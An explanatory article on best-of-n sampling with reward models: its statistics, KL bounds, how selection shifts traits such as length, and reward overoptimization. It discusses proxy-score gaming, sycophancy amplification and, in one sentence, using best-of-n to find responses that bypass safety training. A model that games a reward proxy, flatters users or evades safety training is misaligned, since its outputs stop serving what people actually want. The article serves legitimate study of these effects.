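# What best-of-n selection amplifies as the number of samples grows

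## What is best-of-n selection, and why does the size of the pool matter?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n responses to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the response with the highest score. Papers also call the method best-of-n sampling, reranking or, more loosely, rejection sampling. Its main setting is n, the number of responses drawn. As n grows, the returned answers show more of whatever traits the reward model scores highly. These include accuracy or usefulness, but may also include length, bullet points, agreement with the user or a confident tone.

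### How a pool of responses arises

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can lead to a different argument or conclusion, so two runs on the same prompt rarely give the same long answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Best-of-n needs a temperature well above zero, because at zero the program always takes the most likely token, so all n responses would be identical and there would be nothing to select from.

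The model that generates the responses is called the base policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions), and the n responses to one prompt form the sample pool. Selection can only return a response from this pool, so the pool's size matters partly because a larger pool is more likely to contain rare responses. If the base policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand tries, a pool of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a pool of 1,024 has about a 64% chance. Whether the program then returns that answer depends on the reward model.

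### How the reward model learns its scores

People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give an answer a score, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early example from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They built their reward model by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a post and a summary.

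The link between scores and choices is a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, calls it the standard basis for reward models. If the scores of responses A and B are r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

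If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that the labeller chooses A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Here it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so choices the model rated less probable change the scores more.

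The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point formally in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is harmless for best-of-n, which needs only the order of the responses within one pool. If a reward model exaggerates every gap but keeps the same order, best-of-n will select the same answers.

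### Where the method came from and who uses it

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites two OpenAI projects for the method. One is the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, although they mainly used their reward model for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to score higher. The other is WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references, which relied mainly on best-of-n selection.

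In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) drew 4, 16 or 64 answers at a temperature of 0.8 and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. They trained the reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons. With the largest model, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time, and to an answer by a person using the same browser 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues noted that selection improves answers without further training of the language model but uses more computation on every question.

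Developers still use best-of-n and related techniques. Lambert writes that techniques related to best-of-n, though not necessarily best-of-n itself, often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query. He also describes a training method in which developers select the best responses and then fine-tune the model on them, with 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt and temperatures commonly between 0.7 and 1.0. Beirami and colleagues report that Meta did this with Llama 2. They also list recent uses of best-of-n as a baseline in studies of how far extra computation improves answers, as a target for models trained to imitate selected output in one try, and as a way to find responses that get past a model's safety training.

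### Why the score is only a proxy

Liu and colleagues give a comparison that shows how a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct label. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and advised the user to check a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also several times longer and more carefully hedged. One label doesn't show which of these properties led to the preference. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model will learn to score answers more highly for whatever properties winning answers tend to have. If longer answers win more often, it can reward length even where the extra length adds nothing.

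The score is thus a measurable proxy for the quality that people care about. As the pool grows, the selected response tends to have a higher score, and the highest-scoring responses include some whose scores are too high. Suppose that each score equals the true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. On average, error then accounts for half of a top response's lead over the others. The selected response's true quality still rises with n in this case, but only half as fast as its score. For quality to fall, there must be a further problem, such as errors that are largest among the highest-scoring responses.

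Quality can fall as selection grows stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a synthetic setting because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. In place of human judges, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected responses by the proxy's score while tracking the gold score. As selection grew stronger, the gold score first rose and later declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops improving.

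Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the score rises on new prompts too, and the problem is what the score measures. Better proxies delay overoptimization. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert notes that when Gao and colleagues used larger proxies, performance began to decline later and declined more gently. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

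The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports a result from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed with simulated annotators. With 25% noise in the preference labels, roughly the rate of disagreement in real annotation, best-of-n got worse once n went beyond 16, a pool size in everyday use. The turning point depends on the reward model and the data behind it, and WebGPT's largest model still gained from a pool of 64.

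WebGPT also gives a rough idea of how much reward model scores differ from human judgments. Beirami and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks a best-of-n response above a fresh draw from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 64 that limit is 98.5%, but WebGPT's human judges preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. The gap should not be attributed entirely to a faulty reward model, because people disagree about close calls. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

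### Measuring how far selection moves the output

Researchers usually describe the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected responses and the base policy. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each response, and averages this over the responses that selection returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that selection has changed nothing. The standard formula for best-of-n is

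KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The first term arises because a response at the top of the reward model's ranking becomes about n times as likely. The second is subtracted because most returned responses fall a little short of the top and gain less. For n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (after rounding), and for n = 1,024 it gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats. The divergence grows a little more than threefold when the pool grows 64-fold. Beyond small pools, each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats.

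Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had quoted for years as an equality, is an upper bound. A simple counterexample shows how loose it can be. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model scores one higher, selection can at most make the higher-scoring output certain. That doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

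The formula overstates the divergence when the same response appears in the pool more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million, this bound is under 0.0005 nats for a pool of 16 and about 2.1 nats for a pool of 1,024, which is too large to guarantee a useful figure. A particular answer of several paragraphs usually has a probability far below one in a million, so the formula should be nearly exact for such answers even with large pools. It can be far off for yes-or-no answers and other very short replies.

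Gao and colleagues found that the divergence also gives a compact description of overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score under best-of-n by

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished by twice that distance. Since d grows so slowly with n, from 1.35 at n = 16 to 2.44 at n = 1,024, a pool can become many times larger before the curve turns. The divergence measures only distance, though. Two reward models can produce the same 1.84 nats, one by favouring correct answers and the other by favouring long ones.

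### What counts as a large pool

| n | KL formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate by the reward model's own ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | Smallest WebGPT model, Nakano and colleagues |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | Onset of decline in AlpacaFarm with noisy labels, reported by Ichihara and colleagues |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | Largest WebGPT model, Nakano and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | Close to the 1,000 samples on which Gao and colleagues based their curve |
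| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | Test of that curve, Gao and colleagues |

People ordinarily sample tens of responses, and compute is an obvious reason. Each response takes a full run of the language model, so going from 64 responses to 1,024 takes sixteen times as much generation compute and adds less than 3 nats of divergence. Beirami and colleagues treat n below 1,000 as the range of general interest and find very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence within it.

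A few studies go further, with pools of thousands or tens of thousands of samples. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using pools of up to 1,000, then tested its prediction with 60,000. One large pool per prompt also serves for every smaller n, because an estimator from the WebGPT project can calculate the average result of selecting from smaller subsets. Their 2022 models were small by present standards, and the gold score was a single number for overall quality. Measurements of particular traits, such as word count or agreement with the user, mostly stop well below 1,000 samples, so claims about those traits in very large pools usually rest on extrapolation.

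## How does selection change how often a trait appears?

Whether best-of-n makes a trait more common depends on how common the trait is among the responses that the reward model ranks highest. As n grows, the returned response tends to be higher in that ranking. Theorem 3 of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect. The paper is mainly about sycophancy, but the theorem applies to any trait with bounded values.

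### Deriving the formula

For each response y to a fixed prompt, let g(y) be the value of the trait. This can be a number, such as a word count, or 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let U(y) be the response's reward quantile, the fraction of the base policy's responses to this prompt that score no higher than y. The proof assumes that two responses in a pool never tie for the top score.

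The n draws are interchangeable, so each has the same chance of being selected. The probability that best-of-n returns a response of a given kind is therefore n times the probability that the first draw is of that kind and is selected.

Suppose the first draw has reward quantile u. Each of the other draws scores lower with probability u, and the draws are independent, so the first draw beats all n − 1 of them with probability u^(n−1). Selection thus makes a response at quantile u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Averaging the trait with these weights gives

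mean of g after selection = n × E[g·U^(n−1)],

where E stands for an average over the base policy's responses.

Now let g equal 1 for every response. Its mean is 1 both before and after selection, so n × E[U^(n−1)] = 1. Multiplying the original mean of any trait by this quantity leaves it unchanged, which means that E[g] = n × E[g] × E[U^(n−1)]. Subtracting this from the mean after selection gives Theorem 3:

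change in the mean of g = n × (E[g·U^(n−1)] − E[g] × E[U^(n−1)]) = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

The covariance is positive when the trait tends to be high on the same responses as U^(n−1), and negative when it tends to be low on them. For n = 2, U^(n−1) is the response's quantile, so responses across the whole ranking affect the covariance. For n = 64, a response at the 99th percentile has U^63 = 0.53, while one at the median has a value too close to zero to matter. How often the trait appears among average responses then affects the outcome only through the trait's overall frequency before selection.

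### No response becomes more than n times as likely

The factor n·u^(n−1) is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same factor as the ratio of best-of-n to base probability. This ratio is at most n whether or not responses tie, because best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single sample produces it.

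If a fraction q of the base policy's responses have a trait, the share of selected responses with that trait can't exceed 1 − (1 − q)^n, the chance that a pool of n responses contains at least one with it. Small pools therefore give some protection against rare traits, however highly the reward model scores them, but almost none against traits that already appear in a tenth of responses. At n = 16, such a trait could appear in up to 81% of selected responses.

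Selection makes most responses less likely. The factor n·u^(n−1) exceeds 1 only when the quantile u is above n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.83 for n = 16 and 0.993 for n = 1,024. With 1,024 samples, selection raises the probability of only the top 0.7% of responses and lowers the rest.

### When scores tie

The assumption about ties matters. In the earlier example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the better one has a reward quantile of 1, so for n = 16 the factor is 16, and multiplying it by the original probability of one half gives a "probability" of 8. Beirami and colleagues derive an expression that handles repeated outputs correctly. If F is the fraction of responses that score no higher than an output and F⁻ is the fraction that score strictly lower, best-of-n returns that output with probability

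F^n − (F⁻)^n.

Here this equals 1 − (1/2)^16, or 99.998%. The same expression gives the chance that the winner comes from a group of different responses with equal scores, if the program breaks ties at random.

Reward models usually output scores with many decimal places, so different long answers rarely tie. Ties are common when a general-purpose language model judges answers with round scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and about two thirds of comparisons between similar candidates were ties.

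Coarse scores also limit the effect of drawing more samples. If 30% of responses share the top score, best-of-16 already returns one of them 99.7% of the time. With more samples, the trait's share stays almost the same as its share among those top-scoring responses.

### Traits that a response either has or lacks

For a yes-or-no trait, it is easier to see what happens by looking at the trait's share at each point in the ranking. Let p(u) be the fraction of responses at reward quantile u that have the trait. Without ties, the base policy's responses spread evenly over the quantiles from 0 to 1, so the trait's original share is the plain average of p(u). Selection replaces this with a weighted average:

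share after selection = ∫ p(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weights concentrate near u = 1. If p(u) changes smoothly near u = 1, the trait's share of selected samples approaches p(1), its share at the very top of the reward distribution, regardless of its original frequency.

Suppose first that p(u) = 0.8u^7. The trait is nearly absent from the lower half of the ranking and reaches 80% at the top. Its share after selection is 0.8n × ∫ u^(n+6) du, which equals 0.8n/(n + 7). Now suppose that p(u) = 16u^7(1 − u). This trait is also rare among low-scoring responses, but it peaks at 79% around the 87th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Its share after selection is the difference between two such integrals, 16n/(n + 7) − 16n/(n + 8), which simplifies to 16n/((n + 7)(n + 8)).

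| n | Responses that become more likely | Share when p(u) = 0.8u^7 | Share when p(u) = 16u^7(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10% | 22% |
| 4 | top 37% | 29% | 48% |
| 8 | top 26% | 43% | 53% |
| 16 | top 17% | 56% | 46% |
| 64 | top 6% | 72% | 20% |
| 1,024 | top 0.7% | 79.5% | 1.5% |

In an experiment that stopped at n = 8, both traits would become more common as n grew, and the second would be more common than the first throughout. By n = 16, the first is more common. The second trait falls back to its original 22% by n = 56 and has almost disappeared at n = 1,024. This pattern could arise if a stock phrase makes a mediocre answer look more helpful but the best answers don't contain it.

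A trait's rise at small n is therefore weak evidence about how common it will be at large n. If p(u) keeps rising all the way to the top, the trait's share can only grow with n, because a larger pool shifts the winner's quantile upward. Even then, small-n results don't show how much the share will grow. Establishing that p(u) keeps rising requires data on the highest-scoring responses, which small experiments rarely produce.

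### Average reward can point the wrong way

The reward tilt is a common summary of how a reward model treats a trait. It is the difference in average reward, on one prompt, between responses with the trait and responses without it. The tilt is easy to measure, but it does not always predict how selection changes the trait's frequency. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample for trained policies that also applies to best-of-n.

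Suppose that half of the responses have the trait and all of these score 1. Of the responses without it, 95% score 0 and 5% score 10, for an average of 0.5. Responses with the trait therefore score half a point higher on average. Best-of-n returns a response with the trait if the n samples include at least one such response and none that scores 10. The probability of this is 0.975^n − 0.475^n, which rises from 50% at n = 1 to 85% at n = 4, then falls to 67% at 16, 20% at 64 and practically zero at 1,024.

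If the score of 10 is changed to 100, the average without the trait becomes 5, so the tilt is 4 points against the trait. But the responses are still in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same answers as before, and the trait still rises to 85% at n = 4. The tilt has the wrong sign for small pools in this version and for large pools when the score is 10.

For pools of two, the right measure is how often one kind of response outscores the other. If q is the trait's original share and W is the probability that a response with the trait outscores one without it, the share changes by q(1 − q)(2W − 1). In the example W is 0.95, and the share rises by 22.5 percentage points. For larger pools, the comparison has to give more weight to the top of the ranking. With no ties, Theorem 3 becomes

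change in share = n × q(1 − q) × (average of U^(n−1) with the trait − average of U^(n−1) without it).

The difference in brackets is a tail gap, whereas the tilt measures a mean gap. The sign of the tail gap determines whether the trait is more or less common at that n than under the base policy. In Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the sign of the tilt predicted the direction of change, so the two gaps can have the same sign in practice. The scores used to compute the tilt are also enough to compute the tail gap, which is the one to report for large n.

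### Traits measured by a number

For word count and other numerical traits, a simple approximation is available if the trait and the reward are jointly normal. This means, roughly, that both follow bell curves and that the trait's average changes along a straight line as the reward rises. A result by the statisticians David and Galambos, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates, then gives

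shift in the trait's mean = ρ × σ × m(n).

Here ρ is the correlation between trait and reward, σ is the trait's standard deviation, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(n) is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for 16, 2.34 for 64 and 3.25 for 1,024. For other values of n, m(n) is approximately the value below which a fraction (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) of a standard normal distribution lies. *When Hillclimbers Beat Genetic Algorithms in Multimodal Optimization* (2015) quotes this formula, called Blom's approximation, which is within about 2% for the four values of n above.

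Suppose that the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with reward. The selected response will on average be 31 words longer than an unselected one at n = 4, 53 at 16, 70 at 64 and 97 at 1,024. Going from one sample to four adds more words than going from 64 to 1,024. Selected responses will still vary a great deal in length, with a standard deviation above 95 words at any n.

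Slow growth also limits methods other than best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if a reward is normally distributed under the base policy, no policy within a KL divergence of K nats can raise its average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The same argument applies to a normally distributed trait. At n = 64, the divergence is at most 3.17 nats, so the trait's average can shift by at most 2.52 standard deviations. Best-of-64 would come close to this limit, with a shift of 2.34, if the trait and the reward were perfectly correlated.

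The approximation's accuracy depends on whether the trait's average keeps rising at the same rate among the best responses when rewards are rescaled to a bell curve. The original rewards don't have to follow a bell curve, because best-of-n uses only their order, and any continuous set of scores can be rescaled to one without changing which response wins. Aouad and colleagues found that a scaling law derived from normally distributed rewards closely fitted their measurements of overall quality, with R² between 97% and 99%. That supports the normal approximation for reward as a whole, but it doesn't show that length or any other single trait keeps rising at a constant rate. The approximation would fail for a trait like the second one in the table.

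### Why the correlation must come from within a prompt

Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. A correlation computed over a whole dataset also includes differences between prompts, which have no effect on selection. Suppose a reward model gives short factual answers about 5 points and long essays about 1 point, because the factual questions are easier. Across the dataset, length and reward have a strong negative correlation. But if longer answers to each question score slightly higher, best-of-n will make the answers longer.

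Landesberg measured how much this can matter, using answer quality in place of a trait. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, with four candidate responses to each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference ratings, so much of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall.

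We can use these numbers to roughly test the normal approximation. Perfect selection would raise quality by σ × m(n), and selection by the judge would raise it by ρ × σ × m(n), so the judge should capture a fraction ρ of the possible gain. That fraction is 47% using the dataset-wide correlation and 27% using the within-prompt correlation, but the judge captured 21.0%. The difference between 27% and 21.0% may come from tied scores or from quality ratings that don't follow a bell curve. The candidates also came from several models and system prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary best-of-n, which samples from a single base policy.

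Averages over prompts can hide changes too. Theorem 3 holds for each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average of the changes on individual prompts. Suppose half of the responses to every prompt have a trait, and the reward model always ranks these above the rest on half of the prompts and below the rest on the other half. The trait's overall share stays at 50% for every n, but at n = 4 it appears in 94% of answers to the first set of prompts and 6% of answers to the second. Reporting results by type of prompt would reveal this difference.

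### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

To apply the WebGPT estimator from Nakano and colleagues, draw M responses to a prompt, score them once and sort them from the lowest reward to the highest. For any n up to M, the i-th response in this order then gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted average of the trait over the M responses is the estimate for best-of-n.

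The weight on the i-th response is the fraction of smaller pools in which it ranks highest. There are C(M, n) ways to choose a pool of n responses from the M, and the i-th response ranks highest in C(i − 1, n − 1) of them, because the other n − 1 members must all rank below it. Each pool is a fair sample of n draws from the base policy, so the average over all pools is unbiased. When M is much larger than n, the weights are close to the factor n·u^(n−1) from Theorem 3 divided by M.

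Suppose M = 4 and the second-lowest and highest responses have the trait. At n = 1, each response has a weight of 1/4, so the estimate is 50%. At n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%. At n = 3, it is 75%. At n = 4, the highest response has all the weight, so the estimate is 100%, based on only one response.

Nakano and colleagues used the method to select responses with one reward model and measure the result with a second, trained on separate data. They found that the second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but expected it to become too optimistic for larger pools. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the method to a proxy and a gold reward model, and *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as standard practice.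 To measure a trait, one replaces the second model's score with the word count or the yes-or-no label. The labels stay valid when the reward model changes, so testing another reward model on the same responses requires only new scores and a new sort.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses M = 256 responses per prompt and computes the weights through logarithms, because the factorials are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Even with 256 responses, the estimate for a single prompt is noisy because a few responses carry most of the weight. At n = 64, the top response has a weight of n/M, or 25%, and the top four together have 69%. Researchers therefore average over many prompts to reduce the noise. Another option is to accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), which studies the same kind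 of estimator for expected maxima, notes that statisticians have long made this choice.

Adding prompts can't extend the curve beyond n = M, because the formula needs at least n responses to each prompt. With pools of 16, the second trait in the table would appear in 46% of selected responses at n = 16, more than twice its original share. The curve would show it falling below 22% only with more than 56 responses per prompt.

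## Do selected responses get longer as n grows?

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) reports that the average length of selected responses differed little between n = 8 and n = 64. The choice of reward model affected length much more. At n = 64, an ordinary reward model selected responses 69% longer than those that a more robust one selected from the same base policy.

### Lengths at n = 8 and n = 64

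The base policy, Gemma-2-9b-it, is a Google chat model with about 9 billion parameters. It answered the prompts in AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary reward model on about 700,000 preference pairs. For the robust one, they added pairs containing answers to unrelated prompts, so that length and formatting would be less useful for predicting the winner. They also trained 2-billion-parameter versions of both reward models and used them to select from the same policy's responses.

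| Reward model | Characters at n = 8 | Characters at n = 64 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9 billion parameters | 3,072 | 2,992 | −2.6% |
| Robust, 9 billion | 1,770 | 1,770 | 0% |
| Ordinary, 2 billion | 2,264 | 2,316 | +2.3% |
| Robust, 2 billion | 1,749 | 1,870 | +6.9% |

The experiment has no n = 1 baseline, so we can't tell how much longer selection had already made responses at n = 8. The results do show that the normal approximation fails for at least one of the two larger reward models. Under that approximation, the shift in length is proportional to m(n), which rises from 1.42 at n = 8 to 2.34 at n = 64, so any shift at n = 8 should be 65% larger at n = 64. If length instead stays the same, the approximation implies that there was no shift at n = 8 either, and both models should select responses of the base policy's average length. But their selections differ in length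 by more than 1,200 characters.

A likely explanation is that length stops rising near the top of the ranking. The median winner is at about the 92nd percentile of reward when n = 8 and the 99th when n = 64. If responses at these two percentiles are about equally long, raising n from 8 to 64 adds almost no length, even if they are much longer than a typical response. Another possible factor is that these reward models compare two responses at a time. The formulas assume one consistent ranking, which such comparisons don't always produce.

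*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, gives figures for a smaller pool of five candidates per prompt. Over 5,000 prompts, the chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The chosen responses probably exceed the average response by less than this, because rejected responses tend to be shorter than average. The longest candidate was chosen on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. If length and reward were jointly normal, a within-prompt correlation of about 0.29 would produce this result.

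These changes are small compared with those reinforcement learning can cause. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses from a policy trained with PPO approached the maximum length the model could generate.

### Why reward models give longer answers higher scores

The bias towards length starts in the training data. In about 60% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues used to train their ordinary reward model, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one. Three of the eight source datasets (SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback) supplied more than half of the pairs, and in all three the chosen responses were longer on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model could match the 60% rate from length alone by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher.

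Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, show how strongly a reward model can come to depend on length. They trained reward models on conversations that Anthropic collected to build helpful and harmless assistants. The preferred response was longer in 58% of their test pairs. Their ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2 picked the preferred response 81% of the time when it was longer, but only 48% of the time when it was shorter. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5, the figures were 81% and 57%. These gaps aren't visible in the models' overall accuracies, which were 66% and 70%.

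Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 outputs from a language model with a reward model trained on the Anthropic data. They found a strong correlation between length and reward, and argued that this correlation conflicts with human intent because length alone doesn't make an answer helpful or harmless.

Reward still correlates with response length in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the rank correlation between the two on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It was 0.61 for an older reward model built on the language model DeBERTa, 0.47 for the smallest of four recent models, and between 0.27 and 0.37 for the other three.

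### What the correlations imply for selection

These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they can't be used directly to predict what best-of-n will do. Fein and colleagues also computed correlations within prompts, using 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Across the five reward models, the correlation between reward and length had an average absolute value of 0.316 with all responses pooled, but only 0.10 within prompts. The researchers repeated the within-prompt measurement on 807 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, again with 64 responses each.

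| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled (rank correlation) | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The pooled correlations are a poor guide even to which reward models favour length most. Skywork-Llama-8B has the lowest pooled correlation of the five but the highest within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval among the four recent models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation changes sign between the two measures. Some of these differences may arise because the measures use different benchmarks and types of correlation.

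To see what the within-prompt figures mean for length, take a base policy whose responses to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60. The normal approximation predicts these changes in the average length of the selected response, in words:

| n | Correlation 0.3 | 0.168 (DeBERTa on AlpacaEval) | 0.065 (Skywork-Qwen-8B) | −0.061 (AllenAI-Llama-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +19 | +10 | +4 | −4 |
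| 16 | +32 | +18 | +7 | −6 |
| 64 | +42 | +24 | +9 | −9 |
| 1,024 | +58 | +33 | +13 | −12 |

The highest correlation in the data from Fein and colleagues is 0.297, for DeBERTa on maths problems. With a correlation of 0.3, selected responses would be 16% longer at n = 16 and 29% longer at n = 1,024. With the four recent reward models, selected responses on AlpacaEval at n = 64 would range from 9 words shorter to about 19 words longer.

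A limit on response length is one of several things that can make these predictions wrong. If the program cuts every response off at 260 words and the scores stay the same, the predicted increase at n = 1,024 falls from 58 words to about 41. Unfinished responses may also score lower, which would reduce the increase further.

The reward may also stop rising with length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of reward against length, which rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. The responses that their ordinary reward models selected at n = 8 already averaged 148 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 179 for Gemma 2. If the curve has the same shape among responses to a single prompt, raising n further should add little length. This is only a plausible guess, because Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve across prompts.

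Using a pooled correlation in the formula can cause a much larger error. For AllenAI-Llama-8B at n = 64, the formula predicts an increase of about 52 words with the pooled correlation of 0.37, but a decrease of 9 words with the within-prompt correlation. Even a correct within-prompt correlation can fail to capture a reversal in the relationship between length and score among the highest-scoring responses, so the weighted estimator described earlier is safer at large n.

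### Padding or better answers?

Longer answers are sometimes better, so an increase in length isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model. Zhao and colleagues note that people often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague answer, and that some users ask for detail. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat length as partial evidence of quality and warn that removing its influence completely can make answers worse.

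*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies trained to satisfy checklists of desirable content. In one experiment, average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but they also made more claims, each of which could be wrong.

Preference labels alone may not separate these effects. Liu and colleagues prove this for the case where a surface feature and true quality are perfectly correlated. A reward model that uses only quality and one that also rewards the surface feature then fit the labels equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. In real data the correlation is weaker, so comparisons that hold length fixed can provide some evidence.

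One such comparison is the length-controlled win rate. In AlpacaEval, a language model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. A logistic regression is fitted to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's estimate of how often the answers would win if this difference were zero. Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.1 + 0.4d, where d is how much longer the answer is than the reference answer, in standard deviations. An answer with d = 1 wins 62% of the time. Setting d to 0 gives a length-controlled rate of 52%.

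In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, raising n from 8 to 64 increased win rates against GPT-4 without making the selected responses longer on average. With the larger ordinary reward model, the raw win rate rose from 50.1% to 57.6% and the length-controlled rate from 36.9% to 40.5%, while average length fell slightly. With the larger robust model, the raw rate rose from 53.2% to 63.0% and the length-controlled rate from 47.7% to 62.8%, while average length stayed the same. Longer answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gains from the extra samples.

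The gap between the two rates does not reliably measure padding, though. For the robust model, it shrank from 5.5 points to 0.2 although average length stayed at 1,770 characters. Fein and colleagues note that the correction is estimated over the whole benchmark, while the effect of length can vary between prompts and between pools. A length-controlled win rate is better for comparing whole systems than for explaining why a particular response won.

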